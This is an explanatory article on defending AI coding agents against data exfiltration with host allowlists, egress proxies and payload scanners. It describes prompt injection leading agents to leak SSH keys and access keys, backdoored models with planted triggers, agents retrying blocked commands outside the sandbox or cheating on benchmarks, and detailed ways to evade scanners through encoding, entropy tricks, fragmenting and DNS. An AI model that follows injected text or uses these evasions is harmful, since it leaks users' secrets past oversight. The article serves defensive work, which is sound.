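# Host allowlists and payload scanning as defences for AI agents' outbound requests

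## What does an AI agent send out, and where can a request be checked?

Host allowlists and payload scanning are two defences against private data leaking through an AI agent. Both act on outbound requests, which are messages that leave the agent's environment for another machine. A host allowlist is a list of the host names (names of machines or services on the internet) that the agent may contact, and the defender refuses all others. Payload scanning searches the contents of a request for secrets such as passwords and access keys, and vendors sell it as data loss prevention (DLP).

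### Agents, prompt injection and exfiltration

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text. A program around it picks out the parts of that text that call for an action, performs the action (such as running a shell command or fetching a web page), and adds the result to what the model reads next. Coding agents use tools to work on software projects. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed eight widely used coding agents and reported that they usually have tools for reading and editing files and for running terminal commands. Unless confined, such an agent can open most files that its user can open, and any program it starts can open a network connection.

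Much of the resulting traffic is legitimate. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux tool for confining agents, lists model APIs (the services through which programs query a language model), package registries and documentation servers as destinations a coding agent has good reason to call. Blocking all network access would be the safest policy, but it would also stop most of the agent's work.

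Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the surrounding program combines the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the web page the agent has fetched into one stream. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls this context flattening. The model has no dependable way to tell which part of the stream carries authority. In the paper's experiments, the user asks only for a summary of a page, and the injected instruction is in the page's title, description, body or link text. A title or description may reach the model through an automatic preview, so the user never sees the text that the agent follows.

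Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to a party who should not have it. Lan and colleagues describe how it happens in five steps: a link enters the session, the program fetches it, the fetched text is added to the context, the model produces a tool call by following instructions in that text, and the tool sends private data out. No step requires breaking into a system. Security researchers have an older name, the confused deputy, for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Lee and colleagues cite a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, where text in a public bug report could lead the agent to read the user's SSH keys (files that log a developer into other machines) and transmit them without asking for approval. They also achieved exfiltration without approval in four of the eight agents they tested.

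### The threat model

The attacker controls something the agent reads, such as a web page, a file inside a third-party module, or the description that comes with an add-on tool. Lee and colleagues found at least one such entry point for every agent they examined. The attacker does not need to know the model or its standing instructions. In Lan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker also cannot change the agent's code, write into the user's chat or read the user's encrypted traffic. The attacker does need somewhere to receive the data, and an ordinary web server is enough.

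Secrets can also leak without an attacker. Lee and colleagues mention accidental misbehaviour alongside deliberate exploitation. For example, an agent that cannot get a test to pass might upload the whole configuration file, including the key, to a public debugging service to get an explanation of the error. The fault may also be in the model from the start. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) deals with models whose weights contain a planted trigger that sets off tool calls carrying private data. The differences between these cases matter for repairing the model, but they look much the same on the network, since in each of them private data is sent to a machine that should not receive it.

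This approach assumes that the defender controls the network route, and it is attractive because it does not rely on the model to refuse an attacker's instructions. Lan and colleagues point out that a check at the moment of the request works whether or not the model obeys its security instructions. Similarly, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) notes that in web applications with a language model inside, limiting destinations can block an attack even after the attacker has control of the model.

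An egress proxy usually does the checking. This is a program outside the agent's environment that all its outbound requests must pass through. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose only way out is a socket that leads to the proxy, and the proxy restricts which domains a process may contact. The restriction also covers the scripts and subprocesses that a command starts. Anthropic adds that file access must be limited too, since an agent that can alter files outside its sandbox could escape it and regain network access.

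Requests are checked at the boundary because the program around the model sees the command in each tool call but not what the command will do. A defender could refuse any call that names a well-known download program, but Wang and Zheng note that hostile code can rename or reimplement the program, so they treat inspecting command arguments as only a useful signal. A connection to another machine has to cross the boundary whichever program opens it. The defender still has to trust the proxy and the operating system's kernel. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws and side channels out of their threat model.

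### One HTTPS request, part by part

A coding agent working on a company's project might, for example, hold an access key that is a random string of 20 characters drawn from 36 symbols (26 letters and 10 digits). There are $36^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{31}$ such strings, too many for anyone to guess the right one, and the key contains $20 \times \log_2 36 \approx 103$ bits of information. But 103 bits fit into 13 bytes, so a very short message can leak the key. Any message from which the attacker can recover those bits leaks it, even if the key itself does not appear in the message. To do its job, the agent needs three hosts: a model API, a package registry, and a code host, where the company stores its source code.

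Suppose the agent searches the registry for a library that reads dates. The tool sends a request to the host `packages.example`, with the path `/search` and the query `q=date+parser`. Nearly all such traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts ordinary web traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS).

The client first sends out a name lookup. Computers connect to numerical IP addresses, so the client queries a Domain Name System (DNS) server for the address that belongs to `packages.example`. This query traditionally travels in plain text. It is itself an outbound request and can carry data even if nothing else follows. If there is an egress proxy, the client can instead send the name to the proxy and let it do the lookup.

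Next the client opens a connection to the address, typically on port 443. One address may serve many unrelated hosts, so it doesn't reliably identify the destination. The client therefore names the host again in the Server Name Indication field at the start of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the encryption. The server needs the name to pick the right certificate, and the client has normally sent it unencrypted.

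*TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies an extension that encrypts the client's opening message, including the server name. An observer then learns which provider the client is connecting to, but not which of the provider's hosts. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) announced the standard in March 2026. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that unencrypted DNS lookups and distinctive IP addresses can still reveal the host, though clients can encrypt their lookups too. A defender can therefore no longer rely on the server name in the handshake to identify the destination.

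After the handshake, the client sends the request. It begins with a method, here GET, which asks for a resource; POST is the usual method for submitting data. The path and query come next, followed by headers and an optional body, such as a file to upload. The headers repeat the host name and can include cookies and access tokens. HTTPS encrypts all of it. According to *Introduction to HTTPS*, a United States government guide, this is true for every method, and an onlooker can see only the domain name, the IP addresses, and whatever can be inferred from the size and timing of the traffic.

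A proxy that only forwards the encrypted stream can read no more than that onlooker. To read more, it has to perform TLS termination, which means that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy. The proxy presents its own certificate for `packages.example`, decrypts the request, inspects it, and sends it to the real registry over a second encrypted connection. The agent's software accepts the proxy's certificate only if the defender has first installed the proxy's certificate authority in the agent's environment. Wang and Zheng make this optional in their tool. Without it, their rules can restrict HTTPS traffic only by endpoint.

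| Part of the request | In the example | Proxy without TLS termination | Proxy with TLS termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | the address of `packages.example` | visible, unless the client encrypts its lookups | the same |
| Connection | an IP address and port 443 | visible | visible |
| Server name in the handshake | `packages.example` | visible, unless Encrypted Client Hello hides it | visible, and again in the headers |
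| Method | GET | hidden | visible |
| Path | `/search` | hidden | visible |
| Query | `q=date+parser` | hidden | visible |
| Headers | type of client, any access token | hidden | visible |
| Body | none here | hidden, apart from a rough size | visible |

Terminating TLS at the proxy exposes all the agent's legitimate traffic there in plain text, including passwords and source code, so anyone who breaks into the proxy can read it.

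The server that receives a request sees all of it, since encryption protects the request only in transit. Websites commonly record the full addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so an attacker who gets an agent to fetch an address containing private data can read the data in the server's log, even if the server sends nothing useful back. A rule that lets an agent "only read" the web therefore offers less protection than it seems to. HTTP classes GET as a safe method, but "safe" means that the request should change nothing on the server, and the query has room for many times the 13 bytes.

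### Where the request goes and what it carries

One way to check a request is to look at its destination. This requires the host name, which is usually available without decryption, and disguising the contents does not affect the result. If the proxy terminates TLS, it can also restrict the method and path, for example to allow downloads from one part of a code host and refuse uploads.

A check can also inspect the content of a request. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) groups data loss prevention (DLP) scanners with the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, because all of them check content for forbidden text or known secrets. A scanner at the proxy can inspect HTTPS traffic only after decryption, and it has to recognise a secret in whatever form it appears.

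Suppose an injected instruction makes the coding agent put its key into a query. If the request goes to an unknown host, the allowlist blocks it by name alone, while a scanner blocks it only if it recognises the key. If the request goes to the company's code host, where the attacker also has an account, the allowlist lets it through because it allows that host. Only a check on the account, the path or the contents could then stop the request.

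A check on the agent's final answer examines neither where a request goes nor what it carries. The agent sends the request mid-loop, before writing its answer, and the answer need not mention it. OpenAI gives the example of an embedded image or link preview that loads in the background while the chat itself contains nothing sensitive. Lan and colleagues found the final answer harmless in 95% of their successful attacks, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports that backdoored models left almost no trace of the leak in the visible response. A filter on the answer may be worth having for other reasons, but it runs too late to stop the agent from sending the key.

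Asking the user to approve each request at least allows a check before the data leaves. Lan and colleagues doubt that users could judge such prompts, since a malicious request may look like a routine connection test. Anthropic reports that people who have to click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve.

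## How does a host allowlist decide?

The coding agent in the running example needs to reach a model API, a package registry and the company's code host, so its host allowlist can be three lines long.

```
model.example:443
packages.example:443
code.example:443
```

Each line gives a host name and a port, and the egress proxy refuses any request that matches no line.

### One request, step by step

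The allowlist works only if all of the agent's outbound traffic goes through the proxy that enforces it. Most software has a setting that sends its traffic through a proxy, but hostile code can ignore the setting and connect directly. The operating system or the surrounding network must therefore block all traffic not bound for the proxy. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, lists network restrictions as one of three mandatory controls for coding agents.

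In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe a strict version of this arrangement that they built for benchmarks, where a coding agent might cheat by looking up the answers. The agent's environment sits on a private network with at most two exits: a relay that forwards requests to the model provider, and an egress proxy for other hosts. A task that needs no other hosts gets no proxy.

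Suppose the agent again searches the registry for a library that reads dates. Its client requests a connection to `packages.example` on port 443 from the proxy. The client sends this request before encryption with the registry begins, so the proxy can read the name without TLS termination. The proxy compares the name with the list and finds a match.

The proxy then looks up the name's address. Whoever runs a domain's DNS records can point the name to an address inside the company's own network. The proxy can often reach internal machines that outsiders can't, so an attacker who controls a listed name could reach them through the proxy. Houlamy and colleagues' proxy rejects a listed name that resolves to an internal address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same rule for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, when it runs on a developer's own computer. Codex also refuses the connection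 if the lookup fails or times out. OpenAI calls the check best-effort because the name may resolve to a different address by the time the connection opens.

Once the proxy has connected to the registry's public address, the client starts the TLS handshake and names the host again in the server name field. A client could ask the proxy for a listed host and then name an unlisted one at the same address. Houlamy and colleagues compare the two names and reject a mismatch. They conclude that an allowed name cannot hide another destination, which is a little too strong, because a client could give the listed name both times and a different one inside the encrypted request, where only TLS termination would expose it. The agent's software also has to run without Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the host's name from the proxy and would cause a strict comparison to refuse the connection.

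In the example the names agree, so the proxy forwards the traffic and writes a log entry. Docker's *Network policies*, the documentation for an early version of the company's agent sandboxes, shows a log that records the sandbox, the host, the rule that matched, the time of the latest request and the number of requests. The sample log has eight requests to `registry.npmjs.org`, which the rule `*.npmjs.org` allowed, and three blocked attempts to reach `internal.corp.com`. A blocked attempt usually means that somebody forgot to add the host to the allowlist, but it may also be the first visible sign of a prompt injection.

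Suppose injected text in a web page leads the agent to put its access key into a query to `collector.test`. The client requests a connection to that host through the proxy, which refuses because no line in the allowlist matches. The client would have sent the query only after the handshake, so the key never leaves the environment. The proxy should also refuse before it looks up the name, since the lookup alone could leak the key.

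The same three-line list gives these results for some other requests:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `packages.example:443` | forward | the name matches, the address is public and the TLS name agrees |
| `packages.example:22` | refuse | the entry covers port 443 only |
| `files.packages.example:443` | refuse | the entry does not cover subdomains |
| a bare IP address on port 443 | refuse | the list contains only names |
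| `packages.example:443`, resolving to `10.0.0.5` | refuse | the address is internal |
| `packages.example:443`, with `other.test` as the TLS name | refuse | the names differ |
| `code.example:443`, for an upload to an attacker's account | forward | the host is on the list |

### Bare entries and wildcards

A bare entry such as `packages.example` matches only that name. Subdomains need their own entry or a wildcard. Docker's *Policy concepts* gives the rules for its current sandboxes, where `*.example.com` covers one level of subdomain, so it matches `api.example.com` but neither `v2.api.example.com` nor `example.com` itself. A double star, as in `**.example.com`, covers subdomains at any depth. To allow the root domain and its immediate subdomains, a user must list both `example.com` and `*.example.com`.

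Codex uses the same symbols, but its `**.example.com` matches the root domain as well as the subdomains. Docker has also changed its own rules. In the documentation for its early version, `*.example.com` matches all subdomains. A list copied from one product or version to another can allow more or less than its author intended, so it's worth testing. Docker has a command that reports whether the current policy would allow a given host.

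If the registry moves its downloads to `files.packages.example`, the search still works but the installation fails. The defender can add a bare entry for that host, or use the wildcard `*.packages.example` to avoid editing the list again. The wildcard also admits every other name anyone creates under the domain. This may be fine for a registry whose operator controls all the names, but many hosting services give each customer a subdomain. An earlier version of Docker's *Local policy* notes that one of the product's ready-made lists includes `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the domain of Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Each storage account has its own name under that domain, so the entry covers an attacker's account as well as the company's.

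Most products also accept deny rules, which make exceptions to a broad entry. In Codex and in Docker's current sandboxes, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Docker's *Organization policies* gives the example of a company that denies `paste.example.com` to everyone, which blocks it even for a team whose own policy allows it. The early version of Docker's sandboxes instead followed the most specific pattern, so an administrator could deny `*.example.com` and still allow `api.example.com:443`. The current rule would block `api.example.com:443` too. The newer rule is easier to audit, since a reader who finds a matching deny rule can stop looking.

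### Why the default is to refuse

An allowlist's strength is that it blocks hosts nobody thought about. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 (the Shostack + Friends Blog reprints the passage). Security engineers now usually call it default deny.

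Saltzer and Schroeder argued that in any large system "some objects will be inadequately considered", and that it is safer if those objects are out of reach. They also argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly because their work stops. Normal use may never reveal a mistake in a list of prohibitions, because it tends to let something through.

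Both arguments carry over to outbound requests. If the defender leaves `packages.example` off the allowlist, the agent can't install a library, and somebody adds the entry that afternoon. A host blocklist, by contrast, would have to include `collector.test` before the attack. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes for a few dollars, and the blocklist allows it until someone discovers and lists it. By then the attacker may already have the key. Shared lists of known malicious domains help against attackers who reuse their servers, but they can't include a domain that an attacker registers for a single target. An allowlist blocks that domain by default.

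A blocklist is still useful alongside an allowlist. NVIDIA's team recommends company-wide blocklists that individual users can't override, so that a developer's hasty approval doesn't allow requests to a destination the company has ruled out.

A product setting called "allowlist" doesn't necessarily deny by default. Docker's early documentation used "allowlist mode" for a policy that allowed all traffic except to listed destinations, and "denylist mode" for one that blocked all traffic except to listed destinations. Whether a policy is default deny depends on how it treats a host that no rule mentions. Even a default-deny allowlist allows almost everything if its only entry is `*`.

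Many products ask the user whether to allow an unlisted host. This lets work continue when the list is incomplete, but it relies on people who may have stopped reading the prompts. Vendors also disagree about how long an approval should last. NVIDIA wants the user to approve each connection that breaks the isolation rules, and rejects approving once and then allowing many runs. Claude Code and Docker's sandboxes add an approved host to the list. NVIDIA's position is safer in principle, but a package installation may open dozens of connections, and dozens of prompts would make careless approval more likely. If an agent works unattended, a prompt is no more useful than a refusal until someone returns to answer it.

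### Names and addresses

Firewalls traditionally match IP addresses instead of names. This works for a machine whose address the company controls, but it works badly for a large outside service, which spreads its load over many addresses and changes them without notice. If `packages.example` moves to an address that isn't on the list, the firewall blocks legitimate downloads. If the registry gives up an old address that is still on the list, its provider may assign that address to another customer, and the firewall will keep allowing connections to it. Even when the address is up to date, the rule also allows connections to every other host that shares it.

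*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. Each type of agent has a short list of allowed hosts. The research and development agents, for example, may contact Anthropic's model API, GitHub's API and the project tracker Linear, while the operations agents may contact the model API, Slack and Telegram. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, enforces the lists and logs what it blocks. One difficulty Maiti names is that addresses change, so the company must either update the policies periodically or install a controller that follows DNS.

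Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, considers address-based rules insufficient for agents on Kubernetes for this reason, and uses Cilium, networking software whose rules can contain host names. Such software reads the answers to DNS lookups and allows the addresses in them. This keeps the list of addresses current, but the firewall still decides by address, so hosts that share an address remain hard to separate. The paper's example policy lets an agent reach only one outside host, the model API, but also lets it look up any name, so the agent could still send data out through DNS lookups.

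Support for name-based rules also varies between cloud providers. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's Kubernetes service supports them but caps each name at 50 addresses, Microsoft's offers them as a paid add-on, and Amazon's built-in network policy doesn't support them, so operators there need Cilium or an egress proxy. The paper proposes a design but reports no measurements of how well it works.

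An egress proxy avoids most of these problems because the client gives it a hostname with every connection and the proxy can look up the current address. OpenAI offers an address-based firewall as a starting point for running Codex in a container, and advises anyone who depends on it to refresh the addresses as DNS records expire or to use a firewall that tracks DNS changes. Address rules remain useful for blocking internal ranges, which rarely change. Houlamy and colleagues put a firewall with such rules behind their proxy so that an attacker who took over the proxy couldn't use it to reach private addresses.

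### Current products and their defaults

The following comparison of the designs relies on the vendors' documentation, which describes how the products should behave but does not show that they do.

| Design | Default | Host not on the list | Further checks on a listed host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | optional; starts with an empty list | asks the user, or refuses if administrators lock the list | none, unless the customer supplies a proxy |
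| Codex cloud | no internet access while the agent works | refuses | optional limit on HTTP methods |
| Codex on a developer's computer | no network access for commands | refuses if the network proxy is on | resolved address |
| Docker Sandboxes | the user picks a preset | blocks and asks, except in the Open preset | optional rules on method and path |
| Houlamy and colleagues' benchmark design | only the hosts a task lists | refuses | resolved address and TLS server name |

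Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty allowlist, which the user can fill in advance or by answering prompts. Its built-in proxy allows or blocks requests based on the host name that the client supplies, and does not inspect TLS traffic. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that code in the sandbox might use this to reach unlisted hosts, and recommends a custom proxy with TLS termination where that risk matters. Claude Code's web-fetch tool runs outside this sandbox and follows separate domain rules.

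Two of the sandbox's defaults favour convenience by letting commands run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, subject to the normal permission rules. Administrators can turn off both behaviours and have good reason to. By default, sandboxed commands can read credential files almost anywhere on the computer, so the network rule may be the only barrier between those files and an attacker.

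In Codex cloud, OpenAI runs the agent on its own machines. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access so they can install what the project needs. The agent then starts with internet access off. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three choices for a user who turns it on: an empty list, a preset called "Common dependencies", or all domains. The user can add domains to either the empty list or the preset. The preset has about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `google.com`. The agent in the running example needs three hosts, so adding those to the empty list would expose it to far less than the preset, which includes services where anybody can open an account.

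On a developer's computer, Codex has one switch that gives commands network access and another, off by default, that sends their traffic through the proxy that enforces the allowlist. If a user turns on only network access, commands can connect to any host. With both switches on and an empty list, commands can't reach any outside host.

Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets for sandboxes on a developer's machine. Open allows all outbound TCP traffic, which includes HTTPS and most other services. Balanced blocks traffic by default but allows a list of model APIs, package managers, code hosts and cloud services. Locked Down starts with an empty allowlist. Docker prompts the user to choose a preset before the first interactive run, and an earlier version of the page shows Balanced already highlighted. Kits, the add-ons that prepare a sandbox for a particular agent, can add allow rules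 even in Locked Down.

Docker's early version allowed the whole public internet by default and blocked only internal addresses, so a prompt injection could have sent data to any public server. A separate Docker platform for agents has also become stricter, but only for new customers, whose accounts start with a policy that denies everything. Older accounts still have a default that allows everything when the list of allowed destinations is empty. Deleting the last entry on an older account therefore allows all requests instead of blocking them, the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

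Houlamy and colleagues' design checks the most before it lets a connection through, and it applies a stricter rule to the model API than to other hosts. Putting `model.example` on an ordinary allowlist opens everything the provider offers at that address, which may include file storage and a web search that runs on the provider's machines, where its traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. By default, their relay forwards only requests for the model to produce text, and it adds the provider's key itself. They have no equivalent for other listed hosts, and they acknowledge that allowing a domain gives the agent access to the whole service. Their experiments measured whether agents could pass a task without solving it, so they provide little evidence about whether private data could leave through the proxy.

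## How does a payload scanner decide, and why is it easy to evade?

The three-line allowlist allows an upload to an attacker's account on `code.example`. A payload scanner might stop that upload because it searches the request for the access key, whatever the destination. Any scanner at the proxy needs TLS termination to search HTTPS requests.

### How scanners recognise a secret

The simplest scanners look for words that tend to appear next to secrets. Lan and colleagues tested a keyword filter that blocks any URL containing `api_key`, `secret`, `password`, `token`, `auth` or a few similar strings. Because the filter looks for these labels rather than the secret itself, it will normally miss a key that injected text makes the agent send in a parameter named `q`. It also blocks harmless requests, such as the coding agent's search of the registry for `oauth+client`, because the query contains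 `auth`.

A regular expression describes the form of a string, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of letters and digits. This works well for services whose keys all start with the same few characters. The key in the running example has no prefix, so the only expression that matches it is "20 letters or digits in a row", which also matches part of many longer identifiers.

An entropy rule scores how evenly a string uses its characters and blocks any string that scores above a threshold, on the theory that random keys score higher than ordinary words. It doesn't need the key to have a label or a known format.

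Exact matching compares the request with a list of the company's real secrets. False alarms are rare for a random 20-character key, because a harmless request is very unlikely to contain the same string. But the defender has to give the scanner each secret, or a fingerprint computed from it, and replace the entry whenever a key changes. A list of usable secrets also makes the proxy a more attractive target for attackers. Exact matching can't protect data that nobody registered, such as a source file the agent wrote an hour ago.

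A classifier trained on labelled examples judges whether a string is a secret, often using the text around it. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.985 for a language model fine-tuned on this task. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of secrets found). A regular expression had already selected the 3,000 test strings, half of them real secrets, so the classifier could discard false alarms but could not find a secret that the expression had missed.

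The even split also makes the result look better than it would in real traffic, where secrets are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 98.5% of secrets and wrongly flags 1.5% of other strings. If one string in a thousand is a secret, about 15 of every 16 alerts are false.

Older kinds of scanner do much worse, even on secrets nobody has tried to hide. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran nine tools on 818 public code repositories where developers had accidentally left secrets. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%. Gitleaks, an open-source tool, had the highest recall, at 88%, but more than half of its alerts were false. The paper attributes the false alarms to overly general regular expressions and poor entropy calculations, and the missed secrets to faulty expressions, skipped file types and incomplete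 rule sets.

More recent results are better, but scanners still miss secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on web applications. The paper's own tool did best, finding 77.8% of the secrets with 86.3% precision. Another scanner, Titus, had 78.4% precision but found only 20.6% of the secrets. Some false alarms occurred because build software puts fingerprints into file names, and these fingerprints look as random as keys.

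A false alarm is more disruptive at an egress proxy than in a code review, where it takes up a few minutes of somebody's time. The proxy blocks a legitimate request, and a defender whose agents keep stalling will soon loosen the rule or switch it off. Basak and colleagues cite an old warning that a tool with too many false alarms may catch nothing, because people stop using it.

### What an entropy threshold can and cannot catch

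For a string of $n$ characters, in which the $i$-th distinct character occurs $c_i$ times, the Shannon entropy in bits per character is

$$H = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{c_i}.$$

The string `aaaa` has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and `abcd` has an entropy of 2. Lan and colleagues published a rule that blocks a URL parameter if its value is longer than 10 characters and has an entropy above 4.0. They say API keys typically have an entropy between 4.5 and 5.5.

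The formula limits how high a short string can score. Every character occurs at least once, so no $\log_2(n/c_i)$ can exceed $\log_2 n$. $H$ is a weighted average of these terms, so it can't exceed $\log_2 n$ either, and it reaches that value only if no character repeats. For 16 characters the limit is $\log_2 16 = 4.0$, and the rule blocks only scores *above* 4.0. A value of 16 characters or fewer therefore always passes, which makes the rule's stated minimum length redundant.

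An attacker who splits the example key into two halves always gets past the rule, but splitting is usually unnecessary. A 20-character key can score at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$, and a random draw of 20 characters from 36 symbols nearly always contains repeats that lower the score. Such keys average about 3.8, and only about 22% score above 4.0. Lan and colleagues' typical range fits longer keys, since a string needs at least 23 characters to score 4.5 and at least 46 to score 5.5.

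A string that uses $k$ different characters also can't score above $\log_2 k$, however long it is. Hexadecimal notation, a standard way of writing binary data, has 16 symbols (the digits and the letters a to f), so a hexadecimal string never scores above 4.0. The rule would pass a hexadecimal copy of an entire customer database, if the server accepted a parameter that long. Entropy measures information per character, but the damage from a leak depends on the total amount of information. An encoding that spreads the same information over more characters therefore lowers the score without losing any of the data.

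A lower threshold catches more secrets, but it also catches more of the agent's normal traffic. These are the scores for some strings that might appear in the coding agent's requests, with averages for the random ones:

| String | Characters | Entropy | Blocked by the 4.0 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date+parser` | 11 | 2.91 | no |
| half of the example key | 10 | at most 3.32 | never |
| `typescript-eslint-parser` | 24 | 3.43 | no |
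| a Git commit ID | 40 | about 3.7 | never |
| the whole example key | 20 | about 3.8 | about one time in five |
| a random key of digits and letters in both cases | 40 | about 4.8 | almost always |

A commit ID is the hexadecimal name that Git, the standard version-control system, gives to each saved version of a project. A coding agent may use these IDs in many of its requests to the code host. A threshold of 3.5 would catch most long hexadecimal secrets, but also nearly every commit ID. To catch half of the example key, the defender would have to lower the threshold below 3.32 and also drop the minimum length, and the rule would then block a search for `typescript-eslint-parser`. Harmless random strings are common. In the benchmark that Basak and colleagues used, the category for random strings and identifiers such as commit IDs had 66,690 candidates, and more than 99% of them were not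 secrets.

### Encoding and encryption

An encoding rewrites a string by a rule that the recipient can reverse, so no information is lost. Web software routinely uses encodings for legitimate reasons. URLs replace some characters with percent codes, and Base64 writes any file using a set of 64 printable characters so that it can be sent as text. If an agent sends the example key in Base64, the attacker still receives all 103 bits, but the request no longer contains the 20 characters on the exact-match list and may not match a regular expression written for the original key.

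Evasion is sometimes unintentional. Lan and colleagues suggest that their model occasionally reformatted a secret without being asked to. An agent with a shell can also use a program to encode a secret, and since programming languages come with encoding functions, the model doesn't need to be good at rewriting strings itself. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a study of covert encoding by language models, distinguishes between a model that encodes a credential in its own output and one that uses a tool to do it.

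Encryption is harder for a scanner to deal with than Base64, because anyone who recognises Base64 can decode it, while decrypting a message requires the key. Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, concede that DLP systems stop accidental and plain-text leaks, but call the search for sensitive data in traffic "an impossible task in the general case", mainly because of encryption and disguise. A long encrypted string may exceed an entropy threshold because encrypted data looks random, but writing it in hexadecimal lowers its entropy to 4.0 bits per character or below.

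A proxy could refuse everything it can't decode. That may be practical for some narrow services, but a coding agent legitimately sends compressed archives, signatures, images and session tokens, and many of these look much like encrypted data.

### Placement and method

A scanner checks only the parts of a request that its rules cover. Lan and colleagues' entropy rule covers the values of URL parameters, so the same string passes unscored in the path, a header or the body. Data in a subdomain can leave in the DNS lookup, before there is an HTTP request to scan.

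Commercial products have also had gaps of this kind. Broadcom's support article *HTTP put messages are not detecting (On-Prem Detection or Cloud Detection Services)* explains that its DLP software ignores a message posted to the root address of a web server but scans one posted to a file in a subfolder. The same contents could therefore be scanned or ignored depending on the address.

The HTTP method matters for similar reasons. Browsers mostly upload forms and files with POST, so a rule written for office workers naturally starts with the bodies of POST requests. According to Broadcom's *Can the DLP Endpoint Agent monitor HTTP/HTTPS Responses and GET/POST Requests*, the version of its software that runs on employees' computers monitors only POST by default, but an administrator can switch on GET. Broadcom also describes a file-transfer program that uploaded files with GET. The company's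 web scanner did not inspect those uploads until somebody changed a setting. The web scanner also doesn't support PATCH, which many services use to edit existing records, according to Broadcom's *Network Prevent for Web PATCH method monitoring*.

Palo Alto Networks' *Enterprise DLP URL Inspection* describes a newer feature that searches the path and query of a URL with regular expressions, dictionaries and exact matching. This closes part of the placement gap, but the company describes the feature as covering PUT and POST requests, whereas an agent's web-fetch tool normally uses GET. In an experiment reported in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a GET request carried the secret out in its URL.

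A defender can close most of these gaps by scanning every part of every request, whatever the method. This takes more processing and raises more false alarms, since addresses and headers are full of identifiers and session tokens. But HTTP requests have a limited number of parts, which a defender can cover with a checklist, so placement and method are largely configuration problems, unlike encoding.

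### Splitting

Splitting a secret across requests gets past a scanner that judges each request alone. Lan and colleagues had their agent divide a secret into four-character fragments and send each in a separate request, where it could pass for routine usage data. The receiving server then rejoined the fragments. No single request contained the whole secret, and the entropy of a four-character fragment can't exceed $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per character.

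A scanner can also look for fragments of a key, but the shorter the fragments, the more false alarms it raises. The example key contains 17 overlapping four-character fragments, out of $36^4 \approx 1.7$ million possible ones. In a request with 200 random letters and digits, the chance of one of the key's fragments appearing would be about 1 in 500. That might be tolerable for a single key, but a company with a thousand such keys would get about two chance matches per request. With two-character fragments, even a single key would produce about three per request. Real text isn't random, so the exact figures would differ.

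Lan and colleagues recommend instead that the scanner keep earlier requests and look for a secret across them. This helps when the fragments of a secret arrive in order at one host. But the scanner still needs rules for which values to join and how long to keep them, and an attacker can spread the fragments over hours, mix them with ordinary requests, or encode each one first.

### Hosts can be listed, encodings cannot

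A payload scanner is a blocklist for the contents of requests. It blocks whatever matches its rules and allows everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to lists of prohibitions therefore applies to it, because a missing rule lets through something that should have been blocked. Some rules will always be missing, since nobody can write one for every possible encoding.

For example, a 20-character key made from the 36 letters and digits can be turned into any other 20-character string of those symbols by shifting each character its own number of places through the alphabet and digits. Reversing the shifts recovers the key. Any such string, however harmless it looks, could therefore be the key in disguise, and a scanner that has only the string cannot tell whether the agent and the attacker are using such a rule.

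An attacker who doesn't know the key can't choose a rule that turns it into one particular harmless string, but can choose one that turns any key into ordinary words. A code could number a list of 2,048 ordinary words, so that each word carries 11 bits and ten words carry the whole key. The result might read like a strange search query, but it has no random-looking string for an entropy rule to find, and no regular expression for keys would match it.

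The coding agent, however, needs three hosts, and the defender can list them before it starts. A request to `collector.test` fails whether the key is in plain text, encrypted or spelled out in words, so a new encoding doesn't help the attacker. This is the central argument for checking destinations first. It depends on the task needing only a short list of hosts, which is true of much coding work but not of researching a question on the open web.

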